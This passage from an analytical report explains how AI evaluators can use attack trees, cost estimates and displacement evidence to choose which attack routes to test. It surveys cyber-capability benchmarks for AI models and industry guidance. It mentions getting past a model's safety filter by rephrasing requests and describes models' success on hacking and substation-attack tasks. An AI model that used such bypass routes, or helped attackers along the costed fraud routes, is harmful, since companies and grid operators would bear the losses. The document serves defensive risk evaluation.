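Safeguards have to form a blocking set too. A filter that stops a model from writing fake supplier emails closes no route for attackers who can write their own, but a filter that reliably stopped the model from researching who approves a company's payments would close two routes for the low-skilled group. These attackers may also get around the filter. Wideł and colleagues describe *attack–defence trees*, which show each countermeasure beside the step it prevents, with anything the attacker could do to defeat it shown below. If rephrasing a request gets past the filter, the analyst can add rephrasing as a step and test whether these attackers can do it.

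## Ranking the untested routes by what attackers would switch to

The evaluator's five tests left six steps of the payment tree untested or barely tested. If there is time for only two more tests, the evaluator has to decide which gaps matter most.

The ranking can start with each route's cost to the assumed attackers, since they are unlikely to take a route they can't afford. Each step should be priced at the cheapest way to get it done, which may mean paying somebody else. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes a criminal economy in which some groups specialise in breaking into computer systems and most criminals rely on ready-made tools. A model adds little if it only replaces something attackers can already buy cheaply.

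Routes to the same goal can differ in severity. A fake supplier email may produce one payment, while false bank details in the company's records divert every later payment to that supplier until somebody notices. A flaw in payment software may work against every company that uses the software.

The evaluator should then ask how much easier a model could make the hardest step on the route. For example, a model could handle most of the task of imitating a voice, but it can't supply the money for a bribe.

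Attackers are also more likely to switch to a route that is close to one they already use. Criminals whose fake supplier emails stop working already know who approves payments, so they need only a convincing voice to try the same fraud by phone.

### Recalculate the cheapest route

Schneier advises analysts to recalculate the tree whenever somebody discovers a new vulnerability, and evaluators can do the same for a new model. In the original seven-step payment tree, the cheapest route is the supplier email at $4,500.

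Suppose a model cuts the cost of exploiting the payment software (e) from $20,000 to $2,000. The cost of the route {e, f} falls from $28,000 to $10,000, but the cheapest route still costs $4,500. Even if the model made the exploit free, {e, f} would cost $8,000 because the attackers would still need the second approval (f).

Suppose instead that the model cuts the cost of learning who approves payments (a) from $4,000 to $200. The supplier email route then costs $700, less than a sixth of what it did before. Help with office research makes this fraud much cheaper, even though it would be a much less interesting demonstration than help with hacking.

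The evaluator can try this on every step before running any tests. For each step, the table shows which route would be cheapest if a model made that step 90% cheaper. It leaves out bribery because a model doesn't lower the employee's price.

| Step that becomes 90% cheaper | Nothing blocked | Step a blocked | Steps a and d blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4,500 | $9,000 | $28,000 |
| **a.** Learn who approves payments | $900 | – | – |
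| **b.** Write a supplier email | $4,050 | $9,000 | $28,000 |
| **c.** Imitate an executive's voice | $4,300 | $9,000 | $28,000 |
| **d.** Obtain a login by deception | $4,500 | $8,100 | – |
| **e.** Exploit the payment software | $4,500 | $9,000 | $10,000 |
| **f.** Pass the second approval | $1,800 | $1,800 | $20,800 |

Steps a and f have the largest effect when nothing is blocked. Cheaper exploits lower the minimum cost of an attack only after the company has blocked both a and d, so the hacking result matters more to a company whose staff are already hard to deceive.

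The cheaper exploit still helps attackers who can try several routes, even though the cost of the cheapest route hasn't changed. With a budget of $10,000, they could originally afford three routes, and now they can afford four.

### What terrorists did after airports installed metal detectors

These calculations assume that attackers who lose one route will take the next cheapest. The best-known evidence that they do comes from terrorism.

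US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and airports elsewhere soon followed. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 to study how the mix of international terrorist attacks changed. They used vector autoregression, which predicts the number of each kind of attack from the recent numbers of all kinds, so it can detect one kind rising as another falls. They combined this with estimates of how much the numbers shifted after each of six policies began.

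*Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) reports that airport metal detectors were associated with 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, but also with almost 12 more hostage-takings that didn't involve planes and 7 more assassinations. Some other kinds of attack also became less common, so these figures don't mean that the total rose by five. Enders and Sandler found that incidents involving diplomats fell, for example, so a barrier can also reduce attacks it wasn't designed to stop.

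A similar shift followed when the US fortified its embassies and missions in October 1976. Attacks on US diplomatic targets fell from about eight per quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomats and military personnel outside the protected buildings increased. Other attackers looked for ways past metal detectors. Sandler notes that they replaced metal guns with plastic ones and hand grenades with bottles of flammable liquid. An analyst who had drawn "get a weapon past the detector" as a single impossible step would have missed these substitutions.

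CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes, summarises a 2006 review that pooled five studies of airport security. Hijackings fell by about 6.3 per period and other attacks rose by about 6.8, with no statistically significant change in the total. This looks like one-for-one substitution, but the estimates are uncertain enough that the total could also have risen or fallen. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so the five results are not independent.

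### Why many criminals don't switch

Ordinary criminals seem to switch less often. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder to commit, such as better locks and lighting. They looked for displacement, where the crime moves elsewhere or changes form, and for diffusion of benefits, where crime also drops in areas or categories that the measure didn't target.

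The review included 102 evaluations, many of which checked for several kinds of displacement. Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the results:

| What might change | Checks | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
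| **All** | 572 | 26% | 27% |

A change of method, the closest equivalent to a substitute route in an attack tree, appeared in only 11 of 49 checks. In 13 studies that allowed a comparison, less crime moved to other places, on average, than was prevented. The European Crime Prevention Network's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) likewise concludes that offenders giving up and diffusion of benefits often outweigh displacement.

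These percentages probably miss some switching, because a burglar who takes up internet fraud may disappear from the local crime figures. The coding was also fairly loose. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion.

The average also includes many casual offenders, such as shoplifters who won't travel to a distant shop because their local one has improved its security. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects more switching from career criminals, from people who steal for money, and from people who know other methods they can easily use. The criminals in the payment example fit all three descriptions, so 22% is probably too low for them. But even a strong financial motive doesn't guarantee a switch. When banks in New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash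 machines in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell, with no sign that the robbers had moved on to banks.

Familiarity also affects where attackers go next. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders says that terrorists facing higher costs will move to similar attacks. The same reasoning suggests that an email fraudster will probably try a phone call before learning to exploit software, even if both would cost the same.

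### Payment fraud after chip cards

Bank cards are a closer match to the payment tree. A chip creates a new code for each transaction, so a criminal who copies the card's data can't easily use it in a shop. The chip doesn't protect purchases made online or by phone.

*The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019) compares how card fraud changed in several countries (EMV is the technical standard for chip cards). In the UK, losses from counterfeit cards fell to £47.6 million by 2010 and £24.2 million by 2017. Remote card fraud rose substantially over those seven years, reaching £409.4 million. Total card fraud grew by 55%, but card spending also grew, and losses per £100 spent fell slightly, from 7.4p to 7.0p. Much of the increase therefore reflects the growth of card payments, and the totals alone would exaggerate how far criminals had switched.

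Remote fraud later became harder too. In France it fell sharply in 2016 and 2017, after banks and shops adopted stronger checks on customers' identities. Criminals didn't clearly switch to any one alternative. French cheque fraud rose by 9% in 2017, while fraud involving bank transfers fell by 9%. In the UK, online banking fraud more than doubled between 2011 and 2017. The UK also began to count scams that persuade victims to make the transfer themselves, much like the supplier email in the payment tree. These scams cost £236 million in 2017, almost a quarter of all payment fraud, but we can't tell from one year's figure whether criminals had moved there from cards.

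The US switched to chip cards later than the UK, with a different result. King suggested that it might follow the UK, because figures for 2015 and 2016 showed fraud falling in shops and rising online. Fumiko Hayashi, an economist at the Kansas City Fed, later examined debit cards over a longer period and found no surge in remote fraud. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, the remote fraud rate rose by 2.6 cents per $100 spent in the two years before the switch and by less than 2 cents in the two years after it.

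One likely reason is that criminals could still use the old route. US chip cards kept their magnetic stripes, and criminals could make a copy with a deliberately damaged chip so that the shop's terminal would read the stripe instead. Counterfeit fraud on those networks fell from 9.0 cents per $100 in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017, then rose to 9.1 cents by 2021, according to Hayashi's figures for the Kansas City Fed. Fraud with lost or stolen cards almost tripled because these networks didn't require a PIN. American companies had also improved their defences against remote fraud before the chips arrived, which made switching to it less attractive.

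A safeguard that attackers can get around by rephrasing a request may resemble the American chip, because it gives them no reason to switch. AI evaluators should test ways around the safeguard before testing more distant substitutes.

Evidence from terrorism, crime and payment fraud suggests that attackers often switch routes, but that some give up and others stay with the old method. Closing a route usually removes some of the risk, but estimating how much requires evidence about the particular attackers.

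### When attackers respond to the defence

*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) criticises multiplying the chance of an attack by its chance of success and the damage it would do, because these factors can depend on one another. For example, attackers may prefer attacks that are likely to succeed. The formula is a common version of giving each route a fixed probability and testing the most likely first.

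*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes hypothetical attackers who learn how the defender has ranked five possible attacks by likelihood. They avoid the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because those attacks may not work. They always choose the third, so the top two never happen. Similarly, a published coverage matrix could help attackers find the steps that nobody has tested.

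Rankings can mislead even when they are secret. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attackers can choose attack A, which has a 30% chance of success, or attack B, which has a 60% chance. Without any defense, a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for each of them. B looks better to the attackers, so a ranking would suggest spending everything on B.

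But the attackers may be able to find out whether B will work before they try it. There is a 40% chance that they learn it won't, in which case they switch to A. If they can research both attacks, suppose that they choose A whenever both would work. Brown and Cox's numbers then give these expected deaths:

| What the attackers can find out first | Defend only B | Defend both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that would change their choice | 60,000 | 120,000 |
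| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know which row is right should probably protect both targets. At worst, this leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than defending only B, but it could prevent 198,000. Brown and Cox recommend robust choices like this, which make the worst plausible result as good as possible. An evaluator can similarly favour tests that would matter under several assumptions about the attackers, instead of testing only the route that looks most likely.

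Cox replaces fixed probabilities with a two-level model. The defender works out the attackers' best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that leaves them with the worst options. Economists who study terrorism use similar models, in which the government moves first and the terrorists respond, according to *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023).

Suppose the company in the seven-step payment tree can block two steps. Blocking a and b leaves the attackers a $9,000 route, blocking a and d leaves a $28,000 route, and blocking a and f leaves only the $30,000 bribe. The company should block a and f if the costs are right and the attackers care only about cost.

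Those are demanding conditions. The analyst needs to know what the attackers want, which routes they know about, what each would cost them and what they can find out before choosing. Past attacks may not provide this information, as another example from Brown and Cox shows:

| Attackers | Success rate of attack A | Success rate of attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 50% | 91% |
| Ordinary | 5% | 10% |
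| All | 46% | 11% |

Attack B works better than A for both groups. A looks far more dangerous in the combined figures only because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. A defender who relied on the bottom row and pushed attackers from A to B would roughly double the attackers' success rate. An evaluator could make the same mistake with records of malicious AI use, such as those of Guru and colleagues, by not separating skilled attackers from unskilled ones.

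Because all these numbers are invented, they show only that fixed probabilities can lead to bad advice, not how often this happens in practice. A two-level model built on poor guesses about attackers could also lead to bad advice, so it makes sense to try several sets of costs and see whether the ranking changes.

### Whether AI is already changing attackers' methods

Attackers seem to be changing their methods, but it is hard to tell how much AI has to do with it. Software flaws became the most common way in for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's annual study of data breaches, according to the telecoms company's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). They accounted for 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, while the share that began with stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13%, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports.

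In the payment tree, this would be a move from step d to step e. Verizon says that attackers are using AI to exploit known flaws within hours instead of months, which would make step e easier. But these figures are shares of all breaches. If the total number of breaches had risen by about 70%, the number that began with stolen credentials would have stayed the same even though their share fell.

Verizon also reports attackers moving from email to fake text messages and phone calls, which had a 40% higher success rate than email phishing. It attributes the move to people becoming more wary of email, so it looks like attackers would have switched even without AI.

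Hughes and colleagues found much less change in a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums. They searched it for discussions of AI from November 2022 onwards, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*. AI coding tools mostly helped people who were already skilled, while beginners got more use out of ready-made scripts. AI mainly affected schemes that were already highly automated, such as manipulating search results, running social media bots and some romance scams. Hughes and colleagues also saw encouraging evidence that models' safeguards were limiting new kinds of harm.

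Both studies can be right. A few skilled groups can cause many breaches without changing what most forum members do, and Hughes and colleagues didn't examine organised crime groups or government hackers. Neither study shows how attackers use the latest models. Verizon's incident data ended in October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), and the forum study came out in March 2026.

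### An order for the payment tree

The evaluator can now rank the six gaps in the longer, ten-step tree. The last column applies to attackers who have already researched the company and whose supplier emails have stopped working.

| Untested or barely tested step | Cheapest route through it | If a model makes the step 90% cheaper | Extra cost after a failed email |
|---|---|---|---|
| **h.** Take over a supplier's mailbox | $6,000 | $600 | $6,000 |
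| **f.** Pass the second approval | $9,000 | $1,800 | $9,000 |
| **c.** Imitate an executive's voice | $7,000 | $4,300 | $3,000 |
| **i.** Appear as an executive on video | $9,000 | $4,500 | $5,000 |
| **g.** Bribe an employee | $30,000 | – | $30,000 |
| **j.** Change stored bank details | $1,000 plus the cost of j | Unknown | $1,000 plus the cost of j |

The first job is to estimate the cost of step j, which doesn't require testing the model. If that cost is below $3,500, obtaining a login and changing the bank details is already the cheapest route. That route could also divert several invoices, so step j would go to the top of the list.

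Otherwise, step h should probably come first, since no other step can block it. Step f comes next because a model that made it much easier would cut the cost of the route through a stolen login to $1,800.

Step c moves ahead of both if the company learns to stop fake supplier emails. Attackers who have already done their research would then need only $3,000 more to try the phone, compared with $6,000 to start again with a supplier's mailbox. Verizon's figures on phone calls and text messages are another reason to test step c soon. Step i can follow c, and bribery can go last because a model can do little to reduce its main cost.

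## What AI evaluations built on these tools have covered

Since 2024, several groups have used kill chains, ATT&CK or attack trees to choose tests of AI models' hacking ability. Most report how many tasks or techniques a model could carry out. Readers can learn from this where the model can help an attacker, but not which routes remain closed.

Evaluation scores go out of date quickly. In May 2024, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and by late 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 60%, according to Murray and colleagues. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack. All the test results below come from older models, so their successes are still evidence of what AI can do, but their failures don't show the limits of current models. Choosing what to test has not become easier.

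### Tests chosen from real attacks

Google DeepMind started from records of misuse. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence staff had catalogued. They combined these with data on security breaches and chose seven types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI:

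- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a website or network with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept other people's communications
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about

They then divided attacks into the seven stages of the cyber kill chain and looked for bottlenecks. Ten security experts at Google estimated what it would cost to repeat 13 famous attacks without AI, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the 2017 Equifax breach. Any stage that made up at least 10% of the total cost counted as a bottleneck.

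| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing malware or other tools) | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

A bottleneck in this sense is an expensive stage, and not every route has to pass through it. In the payment tree, exploiting the payment software accounts for $20,000 of a $28,000 route, so it would easily qualify, but a stolen login achieves the same thing for $1,000. The experts priced each attack largely as it had happened, so their figures show where the attackers spent their money but not whether they had a cheaper alternative. The experts also estimated the least a sophisticated attacker might spend on each stage, but the shares in the table come from the initial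 estimates.

For the tests, Rodriguez and colleagues took 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs, a testing company now called Irregular. Gemini 2.0 Flash could enter up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of them: both of the trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Its success rate varied by skill:

| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and attribution | 40% |
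| Developing malware | 30% |
| Gathering information | 11% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6% |

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that evaluators have concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglected reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping access to a system after getting in). The results support this best for evasion, because Gemini did best there and a test of exploitation alone would have missed it. The comparison is rough because the groups of challenges may differ in difficulty, and the evasion challenges relied less on long sequences of exactly typed commands. Gemini did poorly at reconnaissance, so the case for testing it rests more on the misuse records.

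The results by skill and difficulty don't show whether Gemini could have carried out any of the seven attacks from beginning to end. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the model couldn't give attackers "breakthrough capabilities". They were probably right, since the model solved only one hard challenge in twelve, but an average score is weak evidence for that judgment. A 6% success rate at exploitation would rule out a route only if the few flaws the model could exploit were useless on that route.

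They also want evaluators to measure how much a model reduces the cost of each stage, which would help in ranking routes by cost. But solve rates don't convert directly into dollars. A model that solves one challenge in ten may save an attacker a month's work if the attack depends on the skill that challenge tests, or it may save nothing.

### One or two tests for each tactic

Another approach is to take a small sample from the whole catalogue. Anurin, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, wrote 15 new challenges, each of which asks the model to find a hidden piece of text by using a particular ATT&CK technique. They used version 15.1 of the catalogue, which had 14 tactics, 202 techniques and 435 sub-techniques. The coverage depends on which of these a reader counts:

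| What the reader counts | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Tactics | 14 of 14 (100%) |
| Techniques | 14 of 202 (7%) |
| Techniques and sub-techniques together | 15 of 637 (2%) |

Even the 100% depends on which of two defensible labels one challenge gets. In that challenge, the model creates a signing key and signs a program with it. The published list of challenges puts it under the tactic Defense Evasion, which leaves nothing under Resource Development. The results give it the number of a Resource Development technique.

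*3CB* acknowledges how much of the catalogue it leaves untested and invites others to extend the benchmark to all 637 entries. This caveat can get lost in other people's summaries. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of AI agents in cybersecurity, lists the benchmark's best result as a 73% success rate for GPT-4o, with coverage of "100% (15/15)". A reader skimming the table could easily think the tests cover all of ATT&CK.

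Even if a model failed all 15 challenges, an attacker would still have plenty of other techniques to try. The 202 techniques fall under 14 tactics, an average of at least 14 each, and the model would have failed only one or two per tactic. An evaluator who wanted to rule out attack routes with 15 tests would do better to use them all on one small tactic that the attack requires.

But Anurin and colleagues wanted to find out what models can do, and spreading the tests out makes sense for that purpose. They ran every model at least ten times on each challenge, with different instructions, and counted it as capable if it succeeded once, which is sensible when one success is enough to show a capability. The repeated runs also showed that a single failure is weak evidence of inability. GPT-4o's success rate, for example, was 25 percentage points higher when it wrote its commands in XML than in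 JSON. OpenAI's o1 models did badly because safety filters interfered, so their low scores are a poor measure of what they could have done without the filters.

Some evaluators attach ATT&CK labels to tests that already exist. *CRAKEN* (2025), which presents an AI hacking agent, sorts challenges from hacking competitions by the techniques needed to solve them. Exploitation for Client Execution has 36 challenges, of which the agent's best version solved 7, while Weaken Encryption has only 9. Giving the number of challenges for each technique is more informative than colouring a cell in the matrix, because it shows how thin some of the coverage is. The selection still reflects what competition organisers like to set rather than what fraudsters or spies need.

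*OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) describes MITRE's framework for testing AI models against its ATT&CK catalogue, along with three trial benchmarks. Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats* reports that the framework sorts tests by ATT&CK tactic, by the reasoning they require, and by how an attacker would use the model. The attacker might ask it for advice, connect it to other hacking tools or let it work alone. Recording how the model would be used is a useful addition to a coverage matrix, since a model that gives good advice about a step may be unable to carry it out.

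One of the three benchmarks is a multiple-choice quiz. Its short version covers 44 ATT&CK techniques in 30 questions, so some questions must cover more than one technique. DeepSeek-R1 answered all 30 correctly, and 91.8% of the 183 questions in the longer version. In the payment matrix, all 44 techniques would be graded "knowledge", the weakest of the five grades apart from a blank.

Another benchmark, with more informative results, tests whether the model can move through a simulated network. Llama 3.1 70B, from Meta, finished one scenario in 8 steps and left 32 traces, while Command R+, from Cohere, took 34 steps and left 200. Cyber Security News also reports that all the models set off three to five times as many alerts as human operators. Alerts affect whether a route is open, because a noisy attack might work against a company that nobody is watching but fail against one with a good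 security team. In August 2025, Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* described plans to test more models and scenarios, and to keep measuring how visible the attacks are to defenders.

### The last stages of an attack on a substation

Most of these tests involve ordinary computers, but *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) uses ATT&CK's separate matrix for industrial control systems. Its 81 tasks concern digital substations, which control and protect parts of an electricity grid. The model reads configuration files in 30 tasks, analyses recorded network traffic in another 30, and interacts with a simulated device in the remaining 21, for example by opening a circuit breaker.

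Keppler and colleagues tested each model with and without a set of tools for communicating with substation equipment. The tools made a large difference to the live tasks:

| Model | Success without the tools | Success with the tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25.5% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% |

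An evaluator who ran only the version without tools might have concluded that Qwen3.5 was little help to someone attacking a substation, when it lacked only suitable software. An attacker would have to write or obtain that software, so doing so should probably be a separate step in the tree. The evaluator could then test whether the model can write the tools as well as use them.

The benchmark covers only the last part of an attack route. In the live tasks, the model can already reach the device over the network, and some instructions give it permission to read and change settings. The benchmark's eight ATT&CK techniques belong to Discovery, Collection, Evasion and Impact. None belongs to Initial Access or Lateral Movement, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the model could get an attacker into the substation's network. GPT-5.1's 98% therefore suggests that attackers who are already inside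 the network could use the model to complete the last part of the route, at least on simulated equipment. Keppler and colleagues note that real devices run manufacturers' own software, which may behave differently.

The benchmark also counts configuration file audits as coverage of Project File Infection, which looks doubtful. Reading a file to spot unauthorised changes may be useful preparation for tampering with it, but it doesn't show that the model can tamper with it.

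### Nine scenarios estimated from two benchmarks

The SaferAI study covers more of the attack than any of these benchmarks, but has much less evidence for some parts than for others. Murray and colleagues based the attack methods in their nine scenarios on DeepMind's seven types, but changed the list, partly because phishing is only one step of an attack. They rated attackers on an existing five-level scale, from amateurs to the most capable states.

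| Level of attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| 1 (amateurs) | Phishing and fraudulent business emails |
| 2 | Data theft with bought logins; stealing logins to sell to other criminals |
| 3 | Denial of service; ransomware against small companies; ransomware against large companies |
| 4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure facility; sabotage of a large one |
| 5 (the most capable states) | Espionage |

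To keep the list short, Murray and colleagues preferred attacks that had been common in the past and dropped those where they expected AI to make little difference. They also dropped combinations that seemed unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. This last rule is risky because an attack may be unrealistic only because the attackers lack a skill that a future model could supply. Murray and colleagues recognise the problem. Their method multiplies the current number of attacks by an estimated increase, which doesn't work when the current number is zero.

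The researchers next needed to estimate how much AI would change each scenario. They considered 24 benchmarks, rejected most of them for reasons such as multiple-choice questions or grading by AI, and kept Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities for a model to find, exploit or repair. The estimators looked at tasks of increasing difficulty from one of the two benchmarks. For each task, they judged how likely attackers would be to succeed at a given step with a model that could solve that task. They made similar estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage.

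Neither benchmark tests social engineering, which means manipulating people into helping the attacker. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this, and assume that a model's score on hacking tasks gives some indication of its ability at other steps. The assumption matters most in the phishing scenario, which closely resembles the supplier email in the payment tree. That scenario also had the largest estimated increase in harm from the AI available in late 2025. The estimators attributed this to models' ability to write personalised emails and research their recipients, which neither benchmark measures.

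The estimate may well be right, but it comes from what the estimators already believed about models, and the benchmark scores add little to it. The test evidence consists of two sets of 40 hacking tasks, so the persuasion steps would be blank in a coverage matrix, even though the study's numbers include them. A reader who sees nine scenarios with up to 14 tactics each could wrongly assume that someone had tested a model at every stage.

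Nine human experts made the estimates for the scenario of ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, told it to answer as five different imaginary experts, and had one human expert check for implausible answers. They also ran the AI estimators on the small-company scenario for comparison. The AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the amount of damage, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the AI's.

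Overall, Murray and colleagues estimated that AI already increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and decreased it in two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. They think the decreases arose partly because the AI estimators predicted that the tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because the AI estimators gave narrower ranges than those in the original estimates, which lowered the averages. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

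The study also leaves out multiple attack paths, as Murray and colleagues say, so it can't show what the ransomware group would do if a developer stopped its model from exploiting software flaws.

### Deceiving people

The gap in SaferAI's two benchmarks is common. Phishing is first on DeepMind's list of seven attack types, but the representative list of techniques in its tests includes none that involve deceiving a person. DeepMind scored models on avoiding detection, developing malware, gathering information and exploiting vulnerabilities. Gathering information can help prepare a phishing email, but a model that does it well might still write an unconvincing email.

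The 15 challenges by Anurin and colleagues include one called "spearphish", which fills the cell for Initial Access. According to the instructions given to the model, its target opens every link received by email. The model has to send a link, set up a program to receive the visit and extract the hidden text from the data that arrives. This tests the technical half of the attack, but not whether the model can persuade someone to open a link.

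The gap probably exists because hacking is much easier to score. A computer can check whether a model has found hidden text, but a realistic test of persuasion needs human participants to persuade. Routes that rely on deception therefore tend to stay untested, even though they include the cheapest ones in the payment tree.

Simulated people are a possible compromise, since using them is cheaper and safer than deceiving real staff. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* includes imaginary employees who have different jobs and levels of caution, and who respond when the model tries to manipulate them. Some scenarios also require the model to find login details in recordings of meetings. But a simulated clerk may be easier or harder to fool than a human one, so it would help to run a few of the same tests with volunteers and compare the results.

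### Tests that follow an attack tree

*CyScenarioBench* is also the only one of these evaluations that builds its tests from attack trees. Irregular studies real incidents, works out what decisions the attackers faced, and turns these into trees that show what each step requires. It then builds new simulated networks in which a model can attempt the attacks. There are three levels of test:

| Level | What the model attempts | What a failure leaves unclear |
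|---|---|---|
| Task | One step | Whether another step would do instead |
| Path | A sequence of steps along one branch | Whether another branch would work |
| Campaign | A full attack with several possible paths | Whether the model lacked the ability or chose the wrong path |

The third column is a judgement about the results and not part of Irregular's description. If a model fails a campaign, the evaluator can test each path separately to see whether the model could have succeeded by choosing a better one.

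Irregular records wrong turns, dead ends and failures to recover from mistakes, which makes this kind of follow-up easier. It argues that tests of isolated tasks underestimate the risk because they hide problems with combining steps. But a model with such problems would look more dangerous in those tests than it is.

The scenarios are private so that developers can't train models on them, even by accident, but this also prevents outsiders from looking for missing branches. Trees built from past incidents probably share ATT&CK's weakness, since they start with what attackers have already done. Irregular could reduce both problems by asking an independent reviewer to draw a tree for the same goal and compare it with the private one.

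### Lists of tasks in biology

The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework, published in 2025, is one of the task lists that evaluators of biological risks use in place of a catalogue of real attacks. It divides the subject into categories, the categories into elements and the elements into tasks. Its developers write questions for a model about each task. The first version covers only bacterial threats. It includes both technical and operational matters, and allows for attackers with different levels of ability.

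This arrangement serves part of the ATT&CK grid's purpose by showing which tasks have no questions. It is also a better starting point than a general biology exam, on which a model could score highly without knowing anything that a particular attacker needs. But the hierarchy is not an attack tree, because it doesn't show which tasks are alternatives and which must be combined. An evaluator would need that information to find the routes.

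The *FUSE* results also suggest that a model's knowledge is weak evidence of how much practical help it would give. A coverage matrix should therefore grade questions about a laboratory task as "knowledge" and list the practical skill in a separate row.

Publishing a complete tree is a bad idea in this field because a list of substitute routes could help an attacker. Evaluators could instead publish how many routes they found, how many the tests ruled out and how many remain untested, and show the tree only to vetted reviewers.

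### What industry guidance and regulators ask for

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends much of the method described here. It advises developers to start from severe outcomes, state their assumptions about attackers, and map possible pathways using the cyber kill chain, ATT&CK and STRIDE. It then advises them to look for bottlenecks where AI could help, consider linking each threat to particular tests, and update the analysis as attackers change their methods.

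It also recommends testing whether a model is significantly better than other available resources at five things:

- planning an attack, for example by collecting information about a target
- discovering a new zero-day exploit
- developing complex malware
- gaining more access within a system
- attacking a well-defended target autonomously

The advice on threat modelling doesn't include looking for ways around a bottleneck once developers have found one. None of the five tests is directly about deceiving people, although the Frontier Model Forum lists social engineering among the skills that evaluators test. A developer could follow the advice and still miss that a phone call could replace a supplier email.

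The Forum says that a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and that developers should combine several kinds of evidence. This is good advice, but running several tests of one route doesn't replace testing the others.

Developers' safety frameworks mostly describe dangerous capabilities rather than routes to harm. As of January 2026, a model reached OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity if it removed existing bottlenecks to attacks, including by automating either complete attacks against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Either ability is enough, as in an OR node, so OpenAI would need evidence about both to show that a model is below the threshold.

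Meta's thresholds describe outcomes, so they are closer to the top of an attack tree. One is widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams. An analyst could draw a tree from that outcome and check how many of its branches Meta has tested. The reviewers asked for something similar when they wanted Meta to set out the individual steps of each pathway.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks the developers who sign it to create scenarios for severe risks and to model how those risks could come about, using up-to-date methods. It doesn't require attack trees or a list of every alternative route with the tests that rule out each one. A developer could therefore describe a few plausible routes in detail without saying how many others there are.

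### Whether anyone reports closed routes

None of the evaluations above lists the routes to a goal and then says which of them the tests closed.

| Evaluation | What it took from these tools | Form of the results | Main gap for finding closed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's, by Rodriguez and colleagues | Kill chain and ATT&CK | Solve rates by skill and difficulty | No results for complete attacks |
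| 3CB, by Anurin and colleagues | ATT&CK tactics | Challenges solved | One or two techniques per tactic |
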